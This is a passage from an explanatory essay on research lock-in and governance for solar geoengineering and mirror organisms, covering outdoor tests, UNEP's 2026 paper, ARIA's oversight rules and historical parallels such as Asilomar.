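It is unclear whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also says. Politico reported that a 2023 presentation to investors mentioned past low-altitude experiments. In early 2026 the chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said there would be no outdoor testing for now, but in March IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that experiments could begin as early as April.

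Some of this reduces the risk of lock-in. Outside scientists can now check the company's claims about its particles, and Yedvab says governments should make any decision about deployment. But a company that writes the first detailed standards for its own industry may influence how regulators later judge it. David Keith, who supports research on solar geoengineering, told DW he was much more skeptical of private money where "the whole issue is trust".

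So far, stopping would be cheap. A government that banned the technology tomorrow would upset some investors and a fairly small number of researchers. That number is growing, since more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, although they disagreed about money, governance and deployment (Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026)). And commercial entry doesn't guarantee growth. By December 2026 Make Sunsets had only 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

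### Pressure to use what is ready

Yedvab argues that the worst outcome would be for governments to realise in ten years that they need the technology and find the research unfinished. This is a reasonable argument for research, but the same need would make a finished technology tempting to use. During a terrible heatwave, a government whose engineers needed another 15 years to develop it would have to respond in some other way, but a government with the aircraft and particles ready would have to explain to voters why it wasn't using them.

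The atomic bomb shows that a government may use a technology that is ready even after the original reason for developing it has gone. The fear of a German bomb ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition, organised by Szilard, against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Lock-in may have played a part, since the government had spent about $2 billion and would have found it hard to explain leaving the bomb unused. But the war with Japan was still killing huge numbers of people, and that might have been reason enough for Harry Truman to use the bomb even if it had cost very little.

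### Does a working technology get used?

Many opponents of solar geoengineering research say that it would put the world on a slippery slope towards deployment. More use isn't bad in itself if the technology is safe, so the objection is strongest where research leads to use that the evidence doesn't support. For lock-in to cause that, several things have to happen:

1. A promising result attracts people who will gain if somebody uses the technology.
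2. Those people acquire real influence over governments.
3. Their influence outweighs both the contrary evidence and the opponents, who can also organise.
4. A crisis or some other demand gives a government a reason to act.
5. Nobody who could stop the government does so.

If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. At 50% a step, the chance is about 3%. A crisis could make several steps more likely at once, and even a small chance matters when the planet is at stake. But anyone who calls deployment inevitable has to believe that every step is close to certain, and must also show that research is the cause.

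History offers several technologies that worked, at least in tests, and that the country which developed them didn't go on to use.

| Technology | Evidence that it worked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rocket engines | American engineers ran them on the ground in the 1960s | The US government cancelled the programme in 1973 without a flight |
| Nuclear explosives for digging | A 1962 American test made a crater about 390 metres wide | The United States never dug a canal or harbour this way |
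| American biological weapons | The US military tested them over large areas | Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969 |
| Gene editing that children inherit | A Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 | China imprisoned him, and no regulator has approved it as a treatment |

Money alone doesn't explain why the atomic bomb was used and nuclear rockets and solar geoengineering were not. The United States spent about $1.4 billion on nuclear rockets over nearly two decades, far more than anyone has invested in solar geoengineering, but gave them up. They were meant mainly to take people to Mars, and once the government lost interest in going, nobody needed them.

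The technologies differ most clearly in whether somebody powerful could gain from using them without waiting for others to agree. The atomic bomb gave its owner an advantage over every rival that lacked one. It also matters whether a good substitute exists. Ordinary machinery could dig canals without radioactive fallout, nuclear weapons already deterred attackers, and many couples can avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos. No other weapon matched the atomic bomb in 1945, although conventional bombing had already burned much of Tokyo.

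These examples are less reassuring than they look. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian engineering and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, so one country's restraint didn't keep others from using a technology or preparing to use it. Technologies that are unused now may also be used later, and at least one American start-up has raised money to work on inheritable gene editing. The examples aren't a random sample either, because historians write more about striking cases than about ideas that were quietly abandoned.

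Ocean iron fertilisation is a closer comparison with solar geoengineering, but its results were disappointing, so it is a poor example of a technology that worked. Several American start-ups planned to sell carbon credits from it. One, Planktos, suspended its plans in 2008 because it couldn't raise enough money. In 2013 governments agreed to allow research but not commercial use, although by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to become binding. Commercial interest had come early but wasn't strong enough to prevent the restriction.

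Solar geoengineering has something in common with both groups. As with the bomb, one country might be able to use it alone, and nothing else is known to cool the planet as quickly. But that country couldn't keep the cooling for itself, and it would have to fly aircraft for decades where other governments could see them. If a neighbour's monsoon failed, the neighbour could blame that country, whether or not the aircraft had caused the failure.

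## When research shows that a technology is too dangerous

Research can also turn people against a technology by showing that it is too dangerous. Scientists may then stop working on it and funders may stop paying for it. This is what supporters of research mean when they say that studying a technology needn't lead to using it. A warning can also help people who never planned to use the technology but were neglecting a problem because they expected the technology to fix it. Policymakers lost this false comfort when ocean iron fertilisation proved disappointing. But a warning can be mistaken, some people will ignore it, and others may learn from it how to do harm.

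### What a warning can do

A mistaken warning can lead people to give up a technology they might have needed. In the earlier example, a technology is equally likely to be safe, and worth +100, or unsafe, and worth −200. Suppose research gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The average loss is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10 from using an unsafe technology by mistake, and 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 from rejecting a safe one. If the technology would be the only remedy in some future crisis, and so worth 600 when safe, the average loss from false alarms rises to 30. False alarms are also hard to discover. People will probably notice the damage from an unsafe technology eventually, but they may never find out what they missed by giving up a safe one.

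A malicious reader can also learn from a warning where the danger lies. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Scientists who publish few details about a danger they discover give sceptics little reason to believe them, but publishing more may help an attacker.

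A warning about a technology only restrains people who believe it and care about the harm. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned these gases in most spray cans four years later, but manufacturers were still disputing the science in the 1980s. Governments didn't agree on worldwide limits until 1987, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

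Whether a technology is too dangerous also depends on how its harms compare with its benefits. Some chemotherapy drugs are so poisonous that no doctor would prescribe them for a headache, yet they are a sensible treatment for leukaemia. Similarly, evidence of harm that rules out a technology with little to offer can be insufficient to rule out one that might prevent something worse.

### The case against mirror organisms

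Some of the scientists who now warn against mirror organisms once hoped to make one. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall that in 2018 they helped start Build-a-Cell, a network of researchers trying to build living cells from molecules. They began work on a mirror cell around the same time because they hoped to learn how life works by rebuilding it, and because mirror-image molecules already looked promising as drugs.

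In December 2024 they joined 36 other scientists in calling for a halt. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group released a 299-page technical report at the same time. Its members included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, and most of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

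They argue that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to trigger a response, and they don't reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If the body couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. They wouldn't need special adaptations to get past each species' defences, so they might infect people, other animals and plants.

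The argument about ecology is similar. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, because much of what living things produce would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many ordinary bacteria can live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues fear that having fewer enemies could make up for mirror bacteria's poorer diet and let them spread like an invasive species.

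They don't trust the usual safeguards either. Biologists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve out of that dependence, and another laboratory could remove it fairly easily. Releasing mirror-image viruses to attack escaped bacteria might reduce their numbers, but according to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, this has "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

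Nobody has seen a mirror organism, so all this is inferred from how the parts behave. IFLScience reports that Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there wasn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively. But the group's recommendation doesn't require a definitive estimate, because the benefits of making mirror bacteria look small. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules without them.

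As a rough calculation, suppose mirror bacteria would save drug companies $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost ten years of the world's economic output, or about $1,200 trillion. Making the bacteria would then be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 in 120,000. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the group was right, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it was, would put the risk at 1 in 10,000, which is 12 times that limit.

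People can abuse this kind of reasoning, because anyone can imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh an ordinary benefit. It is more persuasive here because the feared mechanism is specific and experiments support parts of it. The conclusion would also be different if the benefit were large.

### How scientists and governments responded

Adamala and colleagues asked funders to say publicly that they wouldn't support attempts to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror-image genes or proteins for a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of the ingredients. They recommended no new restrictions on individual mirror-image molecules or on most research into non-mirror synthetic cells. They thought research into detecting and defending against mirror bacteria could proceed openly, as long as nobody built one for the purpose.

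Scientists discussed the proposals at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of the Singapore meeting, reports that in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. It also reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and that in July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

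No treaty bans the work, and many of these restrictions don't cover private money, but the cost still makes the warning harder to defy. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that researchers think making mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. A scientist who disbelieves the warning would still need a funder, and few could afford it. That protection will weaken as the techniques become cheaper. The Straits Times article mentions a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, reported in 2026, that could copy its own genome and divide for a few generations. It also cites an argument by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that an AI model more capable than any today could help make a mirror bacterium considerably sooner.

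### Objections to a ban

Some researchers think it is too early for restrictions. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared such restrictions to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes some of the largest mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that making a mirror bacterium is far beyond present abilities and that restrictions could hold back useful work.

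They are right that a mirror bacterium is still a long way off. In 2022 Zhu's laboratory reported a mirror-image enzyme 883 amino acids long, a remarkable achievement but only one protein. In 2016 biologists at the institute where Glass works made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they didn't know what 149 of them did. A mirror version of that bacterium would need all 473 genes in mirror-image form, working together.

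But the fact that mirror bacteria are still far off is also the best reason to act now. As Collingridge pointed out, a technology is easiest to stop before people depend on it, and few careers and no products yet depend on mirror bacteria. Ellington's comparison with the transistor works less well for an organism, because society could live with cybercrime and gradually improve its defences.

A stronger objection is that a ban might spread to research that has real benefits. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one amino acid of the unusual handedness, and one of them, etelcalcetide, treats dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. The problem is hardest for the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make long mirror-image proteins far more easily than chemists can, which would help drug discovery, but it is also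 one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Banning only the finished organism would permit nearly every step towards it, but banning mirror ribosomes would block some medical research. The Straits Times article reports no consensus on where to draw the line, and suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating cell.

The biology is open to challenge too. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. That would reduce the danger from microbes that have to enter cells. It would matter less for bacteria that multiply in the blood or between cells, which are closer to what Adamala and colleagues fear.

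### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Molecular biologists had a similar argument in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment.

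In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. These included putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria and giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they didn't already have. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but to keep a few experiments off limits.

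The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to use one of four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed one such strain of *E. coli*. It needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory, and bile would kill it in the gut.

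Researchers then tested the hazards that had worried them. British scientists had volunteers swallow the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it normally disappeared from the gut within days. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* inside a maximum-containment laboratory. Mice that swallowed the bacteria didn't catch the virus, although tiny amounts of the virus itself would infect them. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

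James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later said the alarm had been unnecessary, though that was easier to say after the tests than before them. The rules slowed some laboratories and cost them money, but they allowed the work to continue, so scientists could find out that the rules were stricter than necessary. A permanent ban would have prevented that discovery and might have delayed the insulin. However, this was reassuring only about accidents. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and the Soviet Union used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

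### Why mirror organisms are harder to test

Scientists could test the dangers of recombinant DNA because they could make a suspect organism without risking a catastrophe. Rowe and Martin used a virus that infects mice, so a leak would probably not have endangered people. Other laboratories ran similar experiments thousands of times and could watch their staff for illness. If one experiment in 1,000 had made somebody ill, the chance of seeing no illness in 10,000 experiments would have been about 1 in 22,000. An accident with a weakened strain would probably also have stayed local, leaving time to tighten the rules.

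Researchers can safely test only the parts of a mirror organism. They can measure how immune cells react to mirror-image molecules, or study how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. If immune cells detected mirror-image molecules in a way nobody expected, the danger would look smaller. But harmless parts wouldn't prove that the whole organism was harmless, and according to the Straits Times article, some of the main fears can't be confirmed without creating a mirror organism. A single mistake at that stage might be irreversible, so researchers can't build a safety record through repetition.

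This makes it hard to meet the condition that Adamala and colleagues set. Experiments on parts may never provide compelling evidence of safety, and a halt meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. That would be a serious objection if mirror bacteria were the only source of some important medicine, but as things stand, waiting does little harm.

### The UN paper on solar geoengineering

Waiting could do much more harm in the case of solar geoengineering, because the planet is still warming. On 12 May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper on solar radiation modification (SRM), the official name for solar geoengineering, with the subtitle "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". Opponents of research took this as a reason to stop, and supporters found a call for more research in the same paper.

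UNEP begins its summary of findings by stating that current knowledge doesn't support the technology as a "viable climate response" (copied to an online discussion group by de Richter, 2026, in *UNEP*). It considers the technology's feasibility, effectiveness and safety deeply uncertain and says the technology isn't ready for use. Models rely heavily on idealised assumptions and are poorly equipped to predict real outcomes. The unresolved risks include uneven effects between regions and the consequences of stopping abruptly.

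UNEP calls for a broader assessment covering ecosystems, farming, health and society, with more research led by the regions most exposed to climate change. It wants research to remain a "limited scientific inquiry" under global oversight and not to draw money or attention away from emissions cuts.

UNEP reviewed the evidence and found too little to justify using the technology, but it didn't announce a new discovery of harm. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work the paper cites five times, objects that the subtitle blurs this distinction. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, he says that having too little evidence to justify deployment is different from having evidence that the technology isn't viable, and that the major scientific assessments don't support the claim that it isn't viable. He worries that if people hear that science has rejected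 the technology, African researchers will lose their funding while the debate continues elsewhere. They already receive little, since institutions in high-income countries get over 98% of the money, according to a 2025 UNEP issues note.

Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, adds that whether something is viable is partly a political judgement. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago criticises one of UNEP's reasons, that the technology doesn't address the cause of climate change. Sea walls don't address the cause either, yet UNEP supports adaptation. Horton is right that failing to address the cause isn't enough to reject a technology, but UNEP's other reasons don't depend on that one.

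Academics campaigning for an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement draw the opposite conclusion. Their *Precaution Means Non-Use* argues that UNEP recommends research as the answer to problems that research can't solve. UNEP accepts that field experiments can't resolve how the global climate would respond, and that models assume stable, coordinated management. The academics consider the political dangers decisive, because better measurements of particles wouldn't determine who controlled the planet's temperature or what recourse people harmed by geoengineering would have. More research funding could also create the lock-in that UNEP warns about.

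They also disagree with UNEP about the burden of proof. UNEP says precaution "does not mean paralysis", whereas they think it requires developers to show that the technology is safe and governable before going further. They cite a 2025 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. But the court was advising on states' duties in the climate emergency generally and didn't rule on whether governments may fund this research. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, written for an environmental law group, Church (2026) makes the related argument that nobody could test the technology's effects without using it on a large scale for a long time.

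The campaigners are right that no experiment can decide who should be in charge, but facts still affect political decisions. A government deciding whether to support a ban would want to know how the technology might change its rainfall, and so would a free driver. The campaigners also rely partly on climate models to show that the technology is dangerous, while criticising models as too idealised to show that it would help. If the models are poor, they are weak evidence for either claim. But the political dangers would remain even if the models were perfect.

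Supporters of research have a different problem, because no result can end the programme if insufficient evidence always justifies another study. Adamala and colleagues said what kind of evidence would change their minds about mirror organisms, though it may be impossible to get. Supporters of solar geoengineering research would be more convincing if they named a result that would make them stop, such as a given amount of ozone loss or risk to the monsoon.

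The two sides also compare the technology with different alternatives. The campaigners refuse to weigh its risks against those of warming, because they think governments should respond to warming by cutting emissions. Supporters ask what happens if governments don't cut them enough. The UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision, after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Two days later, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) repeated the case against solar geoengineering. Opponents see a failure like that as a reason to push harder for emissions cuts, while supporters think it increases the chance that somebody will eventually want to use the technology, whether or not anyone has studied it properly.

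## Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering, and the choice between permits and bans

UNEP and the campaigners for non-use agree that field experiments can't show how the whole climate would respond to solar geoengineering. Some researchers want to run them anyway, because a small release can answer narrower questions. Governments have to decide whether to ban outdoor tests or permit them, and on what conditions.

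### What a small release can measure

A team studying stratospheric aerosol injection might send a balloon up to 20 kilometres, release a kilogram of particles and steer instruments back through the plume. The team could measure how fast the plume spreads, whether the particles clump together, how much light they scatter and how they react with the gases that control ozone. It could also check whether a nozzle makes particles of the intended size. Climate modellers now have to approximate much of this. A laboratory chamber can reproduce the cold and low pressure of the stratosphere, but the particles soon collide with the chamber's walls.

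In its July 2026 briefing, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes small-scale experiments as releasing between one kilogram and one tonne of material, or none at all. Intermediate experiments could release up to 1,000 tonnes. Mount Pinatubo put 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere in 1991 and cooled the planet by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half, as Erbach (2026) notes in *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament. If cooling were proportional to the amount released, one tonne would cool the planet by about 0.00000003°C and 1,000 tonnes by about 0.00003°C. Nobody could detect either effect, because the global average temperature varies naturally by roughly 0.1°C from year to year.

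### Why a test of the climate resembles use

Suppose researchers want to know whether a programme changes rainfall in one region. They compare the average over n years with the programme to the average over n years without it. If rainfall varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). As a rough rule, a change has to be about twice its standard error before anyone can tell it from chance. To detect a change of size d, the researchers therefore need

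n = 8σ²/d² years.

If the standard deviation of rainfall (σ) is 10% of normal rainfall, it would take 32 years to detect a 5% change caused by the programme, and 800 years to detect a 1% change. To get an answer within ten years, the programme would have to change rainfall by about 9%, which could already hurt local farmers.

The effect on average global temperature is easier to test. With σ at 0.1°C, eight years would be enough to detect a cooling of 0.1°C. But Erbach estimates that 1°C of cooling would take roughly one Pinatubo every year, so a tenth of that would take about 1.7 million tonnes a year. If each aircraft carried 20 tonnes, that would mean around 230 flights a day for eight years, which other governments would have little reason to regard as an experiment.

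Scientists can shorten the wait by combining measurements from many places and using models to subtract known causes of change, but the answer then depends partly on the models the test was supposed to check. Scientists also can't observe the climate that would have existed without the programme. Erbach warns that it may be impossible to assess the risks fully before somebody uses the technology on a large scale.

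A small release also may not show how large particles would grow in a continuing programme, as the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues described in *Science* in 2010. Particles from a small release form in fairly clean air, but in a continuing programme much of the new sulphur would condense on existing particles and make them bigger. Bigger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner, so a programme might need more sulphur than a small test would suggest.

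Researchers could therefore drop a mineral if a small test showed that a kilogram of it destroyed ozone much faster than expected. But a test that found no problems would not show whether millions of tonnes were safe.

### SPICE and SCoPEx

The British water-spraying test that researchers called off in 2012 was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a university project funded by the public research councils. A helium balloon would have held up a one-kilometre hose over a disused airfield in Norfolk while a pump sent water up it. The engineers wanted to see how the hose moved in the wind, because they were considering a giant balloon that could lift a similar hose to 20 kilometres.

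The funders had required the test to pass a stage gate, a point at which a research programme must meet stated conditions to continue. In June 2011 an independent panel found that the test would be safe and legal, but it wanted more work on the other three conditions: explaining the project clearly, thinking through where it might lead and finding out what the public thought. The funders postponed the test that September. More than 50 campaign groups then asked ministers to cancel it, arguing that it was a step towards using solar geoengineering and would send other countries the wrong message.

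Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by two people connected with the project. Not everyone on the team had known about the application. The laboratory and modelling work continued. According to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), Watson now leads a team, funded by the British research agency ARIA, that flies drones through volcanic plumes.

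The Swedish test that public opposition stopped in 2021 was the first step in Harvard University's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment). The researchers eventually wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust, probably calcium carbonate, and measure what happened to it. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in the far north, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment and released no particles.

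In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's advisory committee. They objected that Harvard had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or to Swedish authorities. They also thought the technology could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew in March, and the committee advised against flying until the team had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the balloon.

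Saying little about a test beforehand didn't work either. In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city told them to stop. Its consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

None of these tests posed much physical danger, so better safety checks wouldn't have saved them. The patent gave those who objected to SPICE a legitimate complaint about a conflict of interest.

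### Make Sunsets and Mexico's response

Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits", didn't have to pass a stage gate. Its co-founder Luke Iseman launched its first two balloons from the Mexican state of Baja California in 2022 without asking permission. The balloons carried no instruments that could track whether they reached the stratosphere or measure what their sulphur dioxide did there. The company tells customers that one gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, but it hasn't measured this effect.

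According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Make Sunsets had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes in total by spring 2025 (cited in Mathur 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). That amount is well within the range for small scientific tests, so the releases are probably about as harmless as those tests. But a scientific test is supposed to produce knowledge in return for any risk and alarm it causes, and these releases have produced almost no knowledge.

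Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country, complaining that nobody had notified the government or local communities. The ban would apply to careful scientists as well as to the company Make Sunsets, which moved its launches to the United States. There the company has to report its releases under an old law on weather modification, but it doesn't need approval under that law. The EPA called the amounts released extremely small and said it was examining what powers it would have if the releases grew.

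### ARIA's conditions

ARIA is now the main public funder of outdoor tests, and its rules address several of the problems that ended SPICE and SCoPEx. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, an experiment must be small and release nothing toxic, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Independent specialists assess the environmental and legal risks, and the team publishes their findings. All the teams have signed a pledge to publish their data and let other researchers use any patents for free.

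A team first works out what it needs and looks for possible sites. It then meets local people, who can ask for changes to the plan, and ARIA puts the experiment on hold if too few of them support it. Next, a committee of outside experts examines the science, the risks and the consultation, and recommends approval, changes or refusal. Its members include Kwesi Quagraine, who criticised the subtitle of UNEP's paper, and specialists in ethics, law and Indigenous rights. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision, publishes the committee's letter with a reply and must explain any disagreement. Committee members can criticise the decision in public.

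This process has produced one approval so far. On 9 December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding a test of sea-ice thickening in Canada, provided that ARIA confirmed the team had followed all relevant laws, including Indigenous rights under the UN declaration, and that the team kept talking to local communities. The chief executive replied nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), and work on the ice began in January.

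Only the Canadian team had carried out an outdoor experiment with ARIA's money by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*.

| Experiment | What the team would do | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pump seawater onto winter ice to thicken it, over 0.1 km² at first and up to 1 km² later | First year of tests complete |
| Clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Spray seawater to make clouds reflect more light | Building on earlier tests that had other funding |
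| Charged fog, UK | Give a small electric charge to a patch of fog about the size of a tennis court | Three possible sites; tests in winter 2027–28 if approved |
| Seawater spray, UK | Spray for 5 to 10 minutes at a time and track the droplets out to sea | Outdoor tests no earlier than 2028 |
| Mineral dusts in the stratosphere | Expose milligrams of dust inside a container on a glider and bring it all back | Design and search for a location |

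The team working on seawater spray is still testing droplet sizes in a three-storey steel chamber in Manchester. It plans to move to an enclosed space such as a polytunnel before going outdoors, according to a *Times* article that appears in The WinePress' *UK Scientists To Shoot Salt Water Into The Atmosphere*.

No experiment in the table would release particles into the stratosphere. Such a release would be hard under the 24-hour rule, since Erbach puts the lifetime of stratospheric particles at one to three years. With these rules, ARIA avoids the most controversial kind of test, but its outdoor work will reveal least about the method that could cool the planet most. The dust experiment may show how minerals age at that height, but not how they spread or clump in open air, because they will stay in their container.

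ARIA's main weakness as a regulator is that it also funds the research. Its chief executive answers to Parliament, but he is judging a programme his own agency chose to run, and the outside experts can't overrule him. If he rejected their advice, the public could at least learn of it from the published letters. One approval, for an experiment with ice and seawater, isn't enough to show how strict the system will be with a test that more people oppose.

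### Whose consent counts

ARIA asks for support from people who live near an experiment, and they are the right people to ask about noise, boats and spray. But the Saami Council's main complaint about SCoPEx was that the technology could affect everyone and that a group of American academics had no right to advance it on their own, rather than that a balloon would harm anyone in Kiruna. If everyone with a stake in the technology had to consent, a researcher would have to ask the whole world before releasing even a bucket of salt water, and somebody would certainly refuse.

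The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology lists free, prior and informed consent among the unresolved problems. The term comes from the rights of Indigenous peoples and means that a community agrees in advance, without pressure and knowing the facts. This works best when a project affects a definite place and a recognised body can speak for the people there, but nobody lives in the stratosphere, so a test there has no obvious community to ask.

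NERC, which funds the British modelling studies, sought the public's views on solar geoengineering research. From autumn 2025 to spring 2026 it paid Sciencewise, a programme that supports public discussion of science policy, and the consultancy Hopkins Van Mil to find out what people thought and the values and principles behind their opinions. The resulting report, *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue*, also covers possible deployment.

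A dialogue like this can help a funder learn which purposes and safeguards people find acceptable once they have had time to think. Consent requires more than this, because people must also have the power to refuse. British participants also can't consent on behalf of farmers in India or Kenya. ARIA pays for some discussions abroad, including focus groups in the Philippines with people who live near active volcanoes and have experienced how eruptions affect the local weather.

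Erbach reports that in July 2025 all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement. If governments speak for their people, many people have already refused the technology itself. It would be reasonable to let local people decide about an experiment with only local effects, and to require much wider agreement before anyone builds equipment to cool a continent. Somebody would still have to decide when a series of local experiments has become a global programme.

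### Five sets of rules

The closest thing to a worldwide rule on outdoor tests is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. The treaty's members asked governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. The decision exempts "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting", if researchers need specific data and assess the likely impacts first. The members reaffirmed the decision in November 2024.

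Lawyers often call this decision a de facto moratorium, but it isn't legally binding and has no penalties. The decision also leaves unclear what counts as a controlled setting. A sealed chamber clearly qualifies, but a plume drifting from a balloon is debatable. Small studies can't reveal regional effects, so the research the decision allows may never provide the scientific basis it requires.

In January 2022 a group of academics launched a campaign for a much stricter approach, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would stop funding the development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments on their territory and refuse to grant patents. They would also promise not to use the technology, even if somebody else developed it, and would oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies. The campaigners say they don't want to prohibit climate research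 in general. But a modelling study can contribute both to climate research and to developing the technology, so officials would have to decide which grants counted as development.

In April 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, called for a moratorium on deployment. It also called for full use of the precautionary principle and close monitoring of new projects, and said the EU would keep discussing how to govern research. European governments disagree about research. Germany funds none of it, and its environment agency wants a complete ban, including on field experiments. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers also favour a moratorium on use, but support responsible research and would review the evidence every five to ten years.

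Some of the strictest rules in the United States come from individual states, four of which have bans, according to Erbach. Florida's law, signed in 2025, makes it a crime to release a substance in order to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight, punishable by up to five years in prison. Some supporters of such laws believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. Florida can use its law to stop a university from releasing a kilogram of salt, but it has no power over another country that decides to cool the whole planet.

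*The Case Against Blanket Bans*, a 2026 report from the University of Houston Law Center, proposes state permits instead of bans, with requirements for monitoring, openness and public involvement (Solar Geoengineering Updates, 2026). According to another issue of Solar Geoengineering Updates, the report argues that bans can block research without providing effective oversight. It counted 133 bills on solar geoengineering or weather modification introduced in 38 states since 2023, but only three bans.

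| Rule | Laboratory and computer studies | Small outdoor tests | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
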